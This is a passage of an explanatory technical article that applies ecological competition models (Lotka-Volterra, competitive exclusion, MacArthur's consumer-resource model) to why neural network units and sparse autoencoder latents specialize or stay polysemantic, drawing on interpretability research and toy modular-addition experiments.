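# Resource competition models of why some neural network units specialize and others stay generalist

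## What it means for a network unit to specialize

Ecologists use models of competition for limited resources, such as food, light and space, to predict which species can live side by side and which will drive the others out. An artificial neural network also has a limited resource, its fixed number of internal units, and the data it learns from can contain far more properties than it has units. After training, some properties have a unit to themselves, while others share one or have none. It is an open question whether the ecological models can predict which properties end up in each group. No published work appears to have fitted a full resource competition model to a language model, so any answer has to combine experiments on very small networks, measurements on language models, and studies of the tools researchers use to interpret language models.

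Single neurons differ in how specialized they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, examined a neuron in layer 23 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose automatically generated label is the word "is" in text about state capitals. They gave the model 50 questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's output by factors between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this alone changed the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). Other neurons have no such simple description. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. One fires strongly for lipstick and wild boars, and the other fires for clock faces, tall ground-walking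 birds and combination locks.

### Units, features and superposition

A unit is any element of a network that an observer can read on its own. The usual example is a neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum through a nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a picture containing a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions. The activations of a layer form a vector $\mathbf{h}$, each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, and the vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

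$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, uses "feature" to mean any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and affects behaviour connected with it, so a feature can be curved as well as straight.

A monosemantic unit responds to one feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a polysemantic neuron's activation must shift the model's behaviour on each of the concepts. This matters because a list of the inputs that excite a unit most is weak evidence of what the unit does. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random directions in activation space yielded coherent-looking top-activating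 examples about as often as trained neurons did. The evidence for the capitals neuron is therefore stronger than the evidence for the lipstick neuron, since Arora and colleagues changed the capitals neuron's activation and saw the answers change.

The best-known explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the smallest case, a layer stores two features on one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$, so a positive value means that feature 1 is present and a negative value means that feature 2 is. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they then cancel as if neither were present. If the features are independent and each appears on 1% of inputs, they occur together on one in 10,000 inputs. Each feature has a capacity of one half, where capacity is the fraction of a dimension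 that a feature has to itself.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must represent several features. However, finding such polysemantic neurons does not prove that the layer has more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this arrangement, called superposition, remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, one of which can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

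### Having a dimension and having a neuron

Take two neurons and two features, and let neuron 1 output $f_1$ and neuron 2 output $f_2$. Both neurons are monosemantic. Now turn the two feature directions by 45 degrees. The neurons output

$$\frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

so each responds to both features, and anyone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. Yet the feature directions are still perpendicular, and adding the two outputs and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $f_1$ exactly. Each feature has a full dimension, capacity 1, and neither has a neuron. Shi and colleagues use a rotation of this sort to argue that superposition is a fact about the angles between features, while polysemanticity depends on the coordinates in which someone reads them.

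Elhage and colleagues point to the nonlinear function as something that could make features line up with neurons. Because it acts on each neuron separately, it distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions. They call such axes a privileged basis. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer has an MLP block that processes every position in the text separately, and the hidden neurons of these blocks have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, does not have one, so nothing there favours one set of axes over another.

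Arora and colleagues counted how many units it takes to account for the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the MLP's hidden neurons as when they used the same block's output, where a further linear map has mixed the neurons together. With a better method for scoring each neuron's contribution, about 200 hidden neurons were nearly enough. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap between hidden neurons and outputs. Whatever the reason, the neuron axes are clearly better than arbitrary ones on this task, even though many individual neurons are polysemantic.

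### Reading features with a sparse autoencoder

Where features lie at an angle to the neurons, researchers need some other way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active parts at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the company Anthropic. An encoder takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a value for each of a very large number of hidden units:

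$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit stays silent unless $\mathbf{x}$ points far enough along its encoder direction. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one learned direction per unit, each scaled by that unit's value:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

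Training adjusts all the weights to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\!\left[\;\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert_2\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most units to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a sparser description. The second term includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. A common variant, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

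Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million hidden units. Each SAE had fewer than 300 active units on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and its reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One unit of the largest SAE fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text.

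Templeton and colleagues call these hidden units "features", while Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call them "latents". "Latent" is the safer word because the units are part of the SAE, whereas a feature belongs to the model under study. Feature frequency, the share of inputs on which a feature is present, is a property of the data. It can differ from how often a latent fires, which is a property of the SAE. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S that does not fire on "short" because a latent specific to that word fires instead.

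A latent is dead if it never or almost never fires, but the exact threshold varies between studies. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead only if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, whereas Barez and colleagues suggest a firing rate below 0.01% as one possible cutoff. A latent that fired 500 times in that sample, a rate of 0.005%, would be dead only by the second definition. A latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead by either. At the other extreme, Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

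### Three senses of "generalist"

Calling the dense latents generalists and the rest specialists is ambiguous because "generalist" has at least three possible meanings. A generalist unit could be one that is shared among unrelated features, as the lipstick neuron is, one that fires often, or one that is useful in many tasks.

A unit can fire often without responding to many different things. The 2024 paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the two densest latents were always the same pair across SAEs trained in various ways on the small language model GPT-2. One, active on about 40% of tokens, grows stronger later in the text, and the other, active on about 35%, is stronger near the beginning. Both respond to position, which every token has. Sun and colleagues found latents in the model Gemma 2 2B that raise or lower the probability of words with a particular initial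 letter; the one for T fires on 16% of tokens. In ecological terms, these latents look more like animals that live on one very abundant food than animals with a varied diet.

How often a unit fires doesn't show whether it responds to one feature or several. The GPT-2 SAEs also had a "repetition" latent, active on about 20% of tokens, whose randomly sampled activations mostly looked unrelated to one another. A polysemantic unit can also fire rarely. If it responds to two unrelated features that each occur on one input in 10,000, it fires on at most two inputs in 10,000.

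Whether a unit is useful for one task or many is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the unit's size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the parts of five language models that contributed most to each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They then switched off one task's parts and measured the damage to that task and to the others. When the parts were whole MLP blocks and attention heads (which move information between positions), switching off another task's parts reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as switching off its own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points under one method of scoring the parts and 5.4 under another. When the parts were single neurons, switching off a task's own did far more harm than switching off another task's. A block contains thousands of neurons, so it can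 serve every task while most of its neurons serve few. A neuron can also be useful in many tasks without being polysemantic, as one that only detected negation would be.

### The question, and four views of the answer

For a theory of competition, the most important sense of specialization is whether features share a unit. Can we predict whether a feature will get its own unit, share one, or get none if we know its frequency, its overlap with other features, and its importance (how much the network's training error rises if the network fails to represent it)?

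The angle between two learned directions is a result of training, so a prediction made before training must be based on overlap measured in the data, such as how often two features occur together or how well one can substitute for the other.

"Unit" can also mean a neuron, a dimension, or a latent, and a rule that works for one may fail for the others. Elhage and colleagues observed the same three outcomes for dimensions in their toy models: a feature went unlearned, shared its dimension with others, or had one to itself. But a feature with its own dimension does not necessarily have its own neuron, as the rotated pair shows, and whether it gets a latent depends on a second round of training with a different loss.

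Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from limited capacity and how much from rotation or noise in training. Four views therefore remain possible.

According to the competition view, features and the circuits that compute them compete for limited resources during training, and those that grow faster keep others that need the same resources from developing. This resembles what ecologists call competitive exclusion, in which one of two species that depend on the same limiting resource in the same way is eliminated. According to the optimal-allocation view, training approaches the division of capacity that lowers the loss most, so a feature's benefit and the interference it causes determine how much capacity it gets, regardless of the path training takes. According to the chance view, random initial weights make it easy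 for one neuron to learn several features, and training then preserves this accidental overlap even when the network has neurons to spare. According to the measurement view, an SAE has a limited number of latents and a penalty for using them, so its dead, dense and specialized latents may reflect how the SAE was optimized under those constraints more than how the model represents information.

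## How ecologists model competition, and where the same mathematics appears in machine learning

Competitive exclusion is a consequence of two equations that date from the 1920s and carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the population sizes of two species, then

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1N_1\left(1-\frac{N_1+a_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right), \qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2N_2\left(1-\frac{N_2+a_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right).$$

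Here $r_1$ is the growth rate of species 1 when it is rare and alone, and $K_1$ is its carrying capacity, the population at which it stops growing if species 2 is absent. The competition coefficient $a_{12}$ measures how much each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more member of species 1. *Lotka-Volterra formulation*, part of a free online textbook from LibreTexts, explains that if $a_{12}=2$, each member of species 2 slows species 1 as much as two more members of species 1 would. If $a_{12}=1/2$, it takes two members of species 2 to have the same effect as one more member of species 1.

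### The invasion test

To find out whether two species can live together, ecologists check whether each could establish itself where the other already lives. Suppose species 2 has the place to itself and has reached $K_2$, and a few members of species 1 arrive. Since $N_1$ is close to zero, each newcomer multiplies at the rate $r_1(1-a_{12}K_2/K_1)$, which is positive only if $K_1/K_2 > a_{12}$. With the roles swapped, species 2 can invade only if $K_1/K_2 < 1/a_{21}$. If both conditions hold, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, and the two coexist:

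$$a_{12} < \frac{K_1}{K_2} < \frac{1}{a_{21}}.$$

Take $K_1 = 100$ and $K_2 = 80$, so that the ratio is 1.25, and let both coefficients be 0.9. Species 1 can invade, since 1.25 is more than 0.9. Species 2 cannot, since $1/0.9$ is only about 1.11. Among 100 members of species 1, its growth rate is $r_2(1-90/80)$, which is negative, so it dies out. If both coefficients are 0.5 instead, the ratio lies between 0.5 and 2 and both species survive. Setting the two growth rates to zero gives the populations at which they settle:

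$$N_1 = \frac{K_1-a_{12}K_2}{1-a_{12}a_{21}} = \frac{100-40}{0.75} = 80, \qquad N_2 = \frac{K_2-a_{21}K_1}{1-a_{12}a_{21}} = \frac{80-50}{0.75} = 40.$$

The growth rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ do not appear in the condition, so multiplying faster does not enable a species to invade. Growth rate can matter when neither species can invade the other. If both coefficients are 1.5, species 1 can invade only when the ratio is above 1.5, and species 2 only when it is below 0.67. Between those values, whichever species establishes itself first keeps the other out, so faster early growth can decide the winner.

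The test cannot be replaced by the simpler rule that two species coexist if each is hindered more by its own members than by the other's. The pair with coefficients of 0.9 meets that condition, but species 2 still dies out. Species can also coexist without meeting it. With $a_{12}=1.1$ and $a_{21}=0.5$, they coexist at about 27 and 67, although a member of species 2 hinders species 1 more than one of its own members does. LibreTexts warns that incorrect rules of this kind are common in ecology textbooks, and attributes them to differences in carrying capacity between species, which hide the effect of the coefficients.

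The invasion test extends to any number of residents. A newcomer with carrying capacity $K_0$ can grow only if the sum of $a_{0j}N_j$ over all the residents is less than $K_0$. Ten residents with 20 members each and coefficients of 0.5 give a sum of 100, which keeps out a newcomer with a carrying capacity of 80, although none of them could do so alone. In a network with thousands of units, checking a feature only against its nearest rival could therefore miss most of the competition.

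### Exclusion, its limits and its exceptions

If two species use the same resources in the same way, both coefficients equal 1. Coexistence would then require $1 < K_1/K_2 < 1$, which is impossible, so the species with the larger carrying capacity takes over. This is the competitive exclusion principle, often shortened to "complete competitors cannot coexist". The classic evidence comes from experiments that the Russian biologist Georgy Gause published in 1934. *The Ecological Niche* (Justus, 2021) describes how Gause grew pairs of paramecium or yeast species under constant conditions with nowhere to hide, and one species always drove the other to extinction.

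When the two competition coefficients have the same value $a$, the coexistence condition becomes $a < K_1/K_2 < 1/a$. At $a=0.5$, the larger carrying capacity can be up to twice the smaller, but at $a=0.9$ it can be at most about 11% larger. Ecologists use the term limiting similarity for the idea that two species cannot coexist if they overlap beyond some maximum. In this model, that maximum depends on the ratio of their carrying capacities, so it differs between pairs of species, and ecologists have largely stopped looking for a universal value. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) distinguishes equalizing mechanisms, which bring the species' overall performance closer together, from stabilizing mechanisms, which reduce their overlap. Equalizing mechanisms are never enough alone, because when species overlap completely ($a=1$), no ratio of carrying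 capacities satisfies the condition.

If species affect one another only through what they consume, at most $M$ species can stably coexist on $M$ resources. At equilibrium, each surviving species must have a growth rate of zero. This gives one equation per surviving species, and the unknowns are the $M$ resource levels. With more than $M$ equations, there is generally no solution.

Real communities may fall well short of this limit. *Resource supply dynamics control stability and chaos in complex ecosystems* (Rowland-Chandler, Goyal and Shou, 2026) compares large model communities whose resources regrow, as plants do, with those whose resources flow in from outside, like nutrients pumped into a tank. The number of surviving species can approach the number of surviving resources when resources regrow, but is typically at most half the number of resources when they come from outside.

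All of this assumes constant conditions, and the best-known exceptions come from conditions that vary. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that dozens of species of phytoplankton share the same well-mixed water although only a handful of nutrients limit their growth. This is the paradox of the plankton. One of Hutchinson's explanations was that the seasons change which species has the advantage before any of them can finish excluding the rest. Variation in space can have the same effect. Lecture slides for UNBC's *BIOL 410 Population and Community Ecology* use two barnacles as an example. *Balanus* pries *Chthamalus* off the rocks low on the shore but cannot stand long exposure to air, so *Chthamalus* survives higher up. (Neutral theory, which assumes that species do not differ in competitive ability at all, explains diversity by chance instead.)

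Environmental variation has a close parallel in a neural network, where every input is a new set of conditions. Features that rarely occur together can share one dimension, much as two species can share a pond if they are active in different seasons. A theory that treats features as species and dimensions as resources would rule out superposition if it made no allowance for this kind of variation.

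### When specialists beat generalists

The competition equations take each species' habits as given. To explain why some species have narrow habits and others broad ones, ecologists use a method that Richard Levins developed in the 1960s. They plot how well an organism could do on food A against how well it could do on food B, for every body plan it could have. The outer edge of these points is a trade-off curve, and its shape largely determines which strategy does best.

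Suppose two foods are equally common and performance on each ranges from 0 to 1. A specialist scores 1 on one food and 0 on the other, averaging 0.5. If the trade-off curve bulges outward, say $e_A^2+e_B^2=1$, a generalist can score 0.71 on both foods, a higher average than either specialist's. If the curve bows inward, say $\sqrt{e_A}+\sqrt{e_B}=1$, a generalist that does equally well on both foods scores only 0.25 on each. When A makes up 90% of the food, the best point on the outward curve is 0.99 on A and 0.11 on B, so even a curve that favors generalists when foods are equally common can favor near-specialists when one food is much more abundant.

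The generalist with 0.25 on each food wins even on the inward curve if one generation lives entirely on A and the next entirely on B. An organism's long-run success then depends on the product of its scores, so a specialist that scores 0 on B dies out in the first B generation.

To apply this to a network unit, we need to know its trade-off curve. Suppose a unit reads activations along a direction of length 1, which lies in the plane of two perpendicular feature directions and at angle $\theta$ to the first. Its responses to the two features are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, whose squares add up to 1, so the curve bulges outward and favours a generalist. However, a later layer that reads only this unit could not tell which of the two features was present, which hurts performance. Whether it hurts enough to favour specialists depends on which other units the later layer reads, so a single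 unit's trade-off curve is not enough to predict whether it will specialize.

### Does the theory need the word "niche"?

A niche is roughly the set of resources and conditions that allow a species to maintain itself. Textbooks often state competitive exclusion as the principle that two species with the same niche cannot coexist. Justus, a philosopher of science, argues that the concept of a niche is too imprecise to support this principle. Joseph Grinnell, who made the term prominent in ecology in the 1910s, used it for a part of the physical environment, such as the dense undergrowth that suits a bird, the California thrasher. In 1927 Charles Elton used it for an animal's role in its community, which he compared to that of a vicar. In 1957 Hutchinson defined it as the region of an abstract space in which a species can persist, with one axis for each condition that affects the species.

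These definitions differ in basic ways. Grinnell and Elton both allowed for vacant niches, but gave no way to tell where one vacant niche ends and the next begins. Hutchinson solved this by using the survival of an actual species to set the boundaries, but a niche defined this way cannot explain why that species survives. Justus finds the same gap in Gause's book, which states that the competition coefficient is near 1 for species in the same niche and zero for species in different ones, but does not show how to calculate the coefficient from a description of two niches. Lotka had already shown mathematically, without using the word "niche", that competitors with different foods can coexist.

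The criticism does not invalidate the equations, and it applies especially to neural networks. Saying that a feature occupies a niche because a trained network has a unit devoted to it only redescribes the outcome, though it is an easy conclusion to draw. A useful theory needs competition coefficients that researchers can calculate from other measurements before they know which competitors survive.

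### Competition as minimization

Robert MacArthur supplied a way to calculate them. In MacArthur's model, species $i$ consumes resource $\alpha$ at a rate proportional to $c_{i\alpha}$ and grows when the energy it takes in exceeds its upkeep cost $m_i$, while each resource regrows toward a limit of its own. If the resources adjust quickly and none disappears, Cui and colleagues show, the model reduces to Lotka-Volterra equations in which the strength of competition between species $i$ and $j$ is

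$$\alpha_{ij} = \sum_\alpha \frac{w_\alpha K_\alpha}{r_\alpha}\,c_{i\alpha}c_{j\alpha}.$$

This is the overlap between two diets. It gives more weight to resources that are rich in energy ($w_\alpha$), abundant when nothing eats them ($K_\alpha$) and slow to regrow (small $r_\alpha$). Suppose species 1 eats seeds at rate 1 and insects at rate 0.5, species 2 does the reverse, and the two foods are otherwise alike. Then $\alpha_{12} = 0.5+0.5 = 1$ and $\alpha_{11} = 1+0.25 = 1.25$, so the coefficient in the two-species equations is $a_{12} = 1/1.25 = 0.8$.

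MacArthur also noticed that the populations behave as if they were descending a landscape. Their growth follows

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = -e_iN_i\frac{\partial Q}{\partial N_i}, \qquad Q = \frac12\sum_\alpha \frac{K_\alpha w_\alpha}{r_\alpha}\Big(r_\alpha-\sum_j c_{j\alpha}N_j\Big)^2+\sum_j m_jN_j,$$

where $e_i$ is the efficiency with which species $i$ turns food into growth. The first part of $Q$ is a squared shortfall, the gap between how fast each resource can regrow and how fast the whole community eats it. The second part is the community's total upkeep. Competition lowers $Q$ until it can fall no further, and a species is absent at the end only if adding a few members would not lower $Q$. Since $Q$ is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the community ends up in the same state whichever species arrives first.

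In MacArthur's model, the competition view and the optimal-allocation view describe the same process, so examining only the final community could not settle the dispute between them. Cui and colleagues identify reciprocity as the crucial assumption, which means that species $i$ must affect $j$ in the same way as $j$ affects $i$. Plants that need carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus together can violate this assumption, because a plant may use up a nutrient that does not limit its own growth. In simulations by Rowland-Chandler and colleagues, making consumption and growth less reciprocal turned stable communities with regrowing resources into chaotic ones.

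Plain gradient descent on a network's loss satisfies reciprocity automatically, because the mixed second derivatives of a function are the same in either order. But the loss generally has many low points rather than the shape of a single bowl, so the order in which structures develop can affect where training ends. The two views should therefore differ mainly in their predictions about the effects of early events in training, such as whether a head start for one feature changes the final allocation.

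### Support vector machines as ecosystems

In one machine learning method the correspondence is exact. A support vector machine (SVM) sorts data points into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest margin on both sides. Only the points closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it goes. Training gives each point $x_i$ a weight $a_i\ge 0$, which is zero for every point that is not a support vector. Howell, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning as Ecology*, showed that the correct weights are the steady state of

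$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = a_i\Big[1+\lambda t_i-\sum_j t_it_jK(x_i,x_j)\,a_j\Big], \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\sum_i a_it_i.$$

Here $t_i$ is the class of point $x_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and $\lambda$ is a variable that keeps the two classes in balance. The kernel $K(x_i,x_j)$ measures how similar two points are. The first equation has the Lotka-Volterra form, with the kernel as niche overlap. Similar points suppress each other if they are in the same class and help each other if they are in opposite classes, as plants and pollinators do. The points that survive, the support vectors, are therefore those with close neighbours on the other side of the boundary.

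Howell and colleagues turned the invasion test into a learning algorithm, EcoSVM, that processes the data one point at a time. If a new point would have a positive growth rate among the current support vectors, the algorithm adds it and recalculates the weights. Otherwise it permanently discards the point. They tested EcoSVM on telling fours from nines in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits (one figure caption lists ones and fours instead). It was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.5% for an ordinary SVM trained on all the data at once, and both kept about 750 support vectors. Some errors occur because the order of arrival matters, as it does in nature. A later point can create conditions in which an earlier reject would have survived, but the algorithm has already discarded that one.

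The result proves that a useful learning problem can literally be a Lotka-Volterra system. The species in this system are data points, so the result does not show that features compete. Features are the resources, and an SVM's kernel fixes them in advance, whereas a neural network has to learn its own.

### Sparse coding of one input

A closer match to the units in question comes from sparse coding, the problem that a sparse autoencoder solves approximately. Take one input $\mathbf{x}$ and a fixed dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each of length 1. The task is to find non-negative activations $a_i$ that rebuild the input while keeping total activity low, by minimizing

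$$E = \frac12\Big\lVert \mathbf{x}-\sum_i a_i\mathbf{d}_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i.$$

This has the same form as MacArthur's $Q$, a squared shortfall plus a linear cost of upkeep. The comparison is an inference from the two formulas, but it takes one step to check. Let each activation change in proportion to its own size and to how steeply $E$ falls as it grows:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = a_i\Big(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}-\lambda-\sum_j(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\,a_j\Big).$$

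These are Lotka-Volterra equations. A unit's carrying capacity is its match with the input, $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$, minus the penalty, $\lambda$. The competition coefficient between two units is the overlap of their directions, $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$. The resource is the part of the input that the active units have not yet reconstructed.

To reuse the earlier numbers, let $\mathbf{d}_1\cdot\mathbf{x}=1$, $\mathbf{d}_2\cdot\mathbf{x}=0.8$ and $\lambda=0$, so the ratio is again 1.25. If the directions overlap by 0.5, the activations settle at 0.8 and 0.4. If they overlap by 0.9, the activations settle at 1 and 0, even though unit 2 matches the input well. After unit 1's contribution is subtracted from the input, unit 2's match with the remainder is $0.8-0.9=-0.1$, so activating unit 2 would make the reconstruction worse.

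Raising the penalty makes exclusion more likely, because subtracting the same amount from both carrying capacities increases their ratio. With an overlap of 0.5 and $\lambda=0.7$, the capacities are 0.3 and 0.1. Their ratio is 3, above the limit of 2, so unit 2, which would otherwise have survived, becomes inactive.

Neuroscientists and engineers have long used a similar system. The locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, gives each unit an internal state $u_i$ as well as an activation:

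$$\tau\frac{du_i}{dt} = \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}-u_i-\sum_{j\ne i}(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\,a_j, \qquad a_i = \max(0,\,u_i-\lambda).$$

In the locally competitive algorithm, input charges up each unit's state, the state leaks away, and active units inhibit the others. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) says that a unit that passes the threshold suppresses its neighbours in proportion to how similar their dictionary elements are to its own. Researchers still use the algorithm. For example, *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) runs it on a chip whose circuits imitate nerve cells.

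This non-negative version of the algorithm settles at the same activations as the Lotka-Volterra equations but reaches them differently. A Lotka-Volterra population at exactly zero stays there, and a very small one takes time to grow, whereas a silent unit in the locally competitive algorithm keeps its internal state and can switch on as soon as the inhibition drops.

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder computes every latent in one pass, without the latents affecting one another. If it used the dictionary directions as its weights, the two units in the example would output 1 and 0.8 however much their directions overlapped. Training has to adjust the encoder's weights so that a single pass comes close to the result competition would have reached.

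The equations therefore describe inference on one input with a fixed dictionary, not training. A unit that loses on one input can win on the next. For example, at an overlap of 0.9, unit 2 wins instead if the input matches it at 1 and unit 1 at 0.8. A latent goes dead only if it loses on practically every input, which depends on how training changes the directions. Training is closer to evolution, which changes the species themselves, than to the growth and decline of populations.

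*What can ecosystems learn?* (Power, Watson and colleagues, 2015) compares population dynamics to the activity of a neural network and evolution to its learning. It shows that, under certain conditions, natural selection on the interactions between species works like Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. In the paper's model, species that are often abundant at the same time evolve to compete less with each other. The comparison is with a simple memory network that has no error signal, so evidence from training runs would be needed to establish that gradient training in a language model behaves this way.

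### Two ways to map the analogy

So far features have sometimes been the species and units have sometimes been the species. The two choices lead to different predictions.

| | Features as species | Units as species |
|---|---|---|
| What they compete for | The dimensions of a layer | Features in the data, or the part of an input not yet rebuilt |
| Abundance | The capacity a feature receives | How strongly a unit fires on an input, or how often it fires across the data |
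| Carrying capacity | The benefit of representing the feature, from its frequency and importance | The unit's match with the input, minus the penalty |
| Competition coefficient | The interference between two features, which depends on how often they occur together | The overlap between two units' directions |
| A polysemantic unit is | A resource that several species share | A species with a varied diet |
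| What exclusion looks like | A feature goes unrepresented | A unit stays silent, or goes dead if it loses on nearly every input |
| Main prediction | Rare, unimportant features lose first, especially if they often occur alongside common ones | Of two nearly identical units, the one with the poorer match falls silent |
| Status of the mathematics | Analogy | Exact for sparse coding of one input, analogy for training |

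The limit on the number of species also works differently in each case. When units are the species, the limit applies to each input separately. If the penalty is above zero, an input with $n$ coordinates can in general support at most $n$ active units, by the same count of equations and unknowns as in ecology. The dictionary can be far larger, since different inputs favour different units. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, in which very few latents are active on any one token, fits the ecological case of a changing environment with few resident species at any moment. When features are the species, superposition allows their number to exceed the limit.

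The meaning of a dead latent also depends on the mapping. If units are the species, a dead latent has lost the competition, and its death may do no harm because a similar latent already does the same work. If features are the species, the loser is a feature that the model or the SAE never represented. Such a feature may leave no dead latent behind, so counting dead latents would not reveal how many features had lost.

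## The view that learned structures compete during training and the fittest survive

A network with random initial weights contains weak versions of many possible solutions to its task. According to the competition view, each solution holds back the others as it grows, and only a few survive. The clearest evidence comes from a task small enough that researchers can list every competing solution before training begins.

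### Circles in modular addition

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks trained to add numbers modulo 59. Each network turns every number from 0 to 58 into an embedding, a vector of 128 coordinates, and feeds the embeddings of the two numbers being added to an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

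Networks that master this task arrange the numbers in circles, so that adding becomes rotating. The circle of frequency $k$ places the number $t$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{p},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{p}\right).$$

At frequency 1, consecutive numbers sit next to each other on the circle, and at frequency 2 the numbers go around it twice. Since $k$ and $59-k$ give the same circle, there are 29 different circles. A random embedding contains traces of all 29 at similar strengths. Ding and colleagues measured these traces with a Fourier transform, which splits the embedding into its frequencies, and called the squared size of each component its signal. By the end of training, only three to five circles had a large signal, and the signals of the rest had shrunk almost to zero.

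In the ecological reading, the circles are species and the signal is the size of a population. To find out what makes a circle likely to survive, Ding and colleagues took 10 random embeddings and trained a network from each one 50 times, varying the MLP's initial weights and the choice of training examples. The initial signal of a circle's frequency correlated at 0.85 with the share of runs in which that frequency survived. They then changed the initial signal of one frequency alone. It survived nearly every time when its signal was far above the rest, and rarely when its signal was far below. This intervention is the best evidence in the study because it shows that a strong initial signal causes survival rather than only correlating with it.

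The other measure of fitness is how a signal changes in the first few training steps. Most signals fall at first because of weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, and the frequencies that shrink least are more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both initial signal and early change distinguished survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, a rule that predicts none will survive is right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is little evidence of predictive skill unless its data contained a more even mix.

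Ding and colleagues treat the embedding dimension as the ecosystem's total resources and weight decay as the pressure that makes them scarce. More circles survived as they raised the dimension from 16 to 128. Without weight decay, the circles at every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize to new sums. The number of surviving circles gradually fell as they increased weight decay.

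These results suggest that most circles do not disappear because of a lack of dimensions. Each circle needs two dimensions, so all 29 would fit into 58 of the 128 available without overlapping. Space could be limiting at 16 dimensions, where only eight circles fit at right angles. In the standard set-up, the scarce resource appears to be the total size of the weights, which weight decay limits. In superposition, by contrast, dimensions are the scarce resource.

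### Where the ecological reading breaks down

If circles compete as species do, Lotka-Volterra equations should describe how their signals change. Ding and colleagues tried a more general quadratic model. It matched the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but errors accumulated when they used it to compute a whole trajectory, and the calculation became unstable. They attributed this to overfitting, and the number of coefficients supports that explanation. As published, the equation for each frequency includes the products of all pairs of signals, which makes 435 products for 29 frequencies. A strict Lotka-Volterra equation for frequency $i$ contains only the 29 products that involve $x_i$ itself. The failed fit is therefore evidence against a much less constrained model than Lotka-Volterra.

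A simpler equation did describe the trajectories well:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j + b_i.$$

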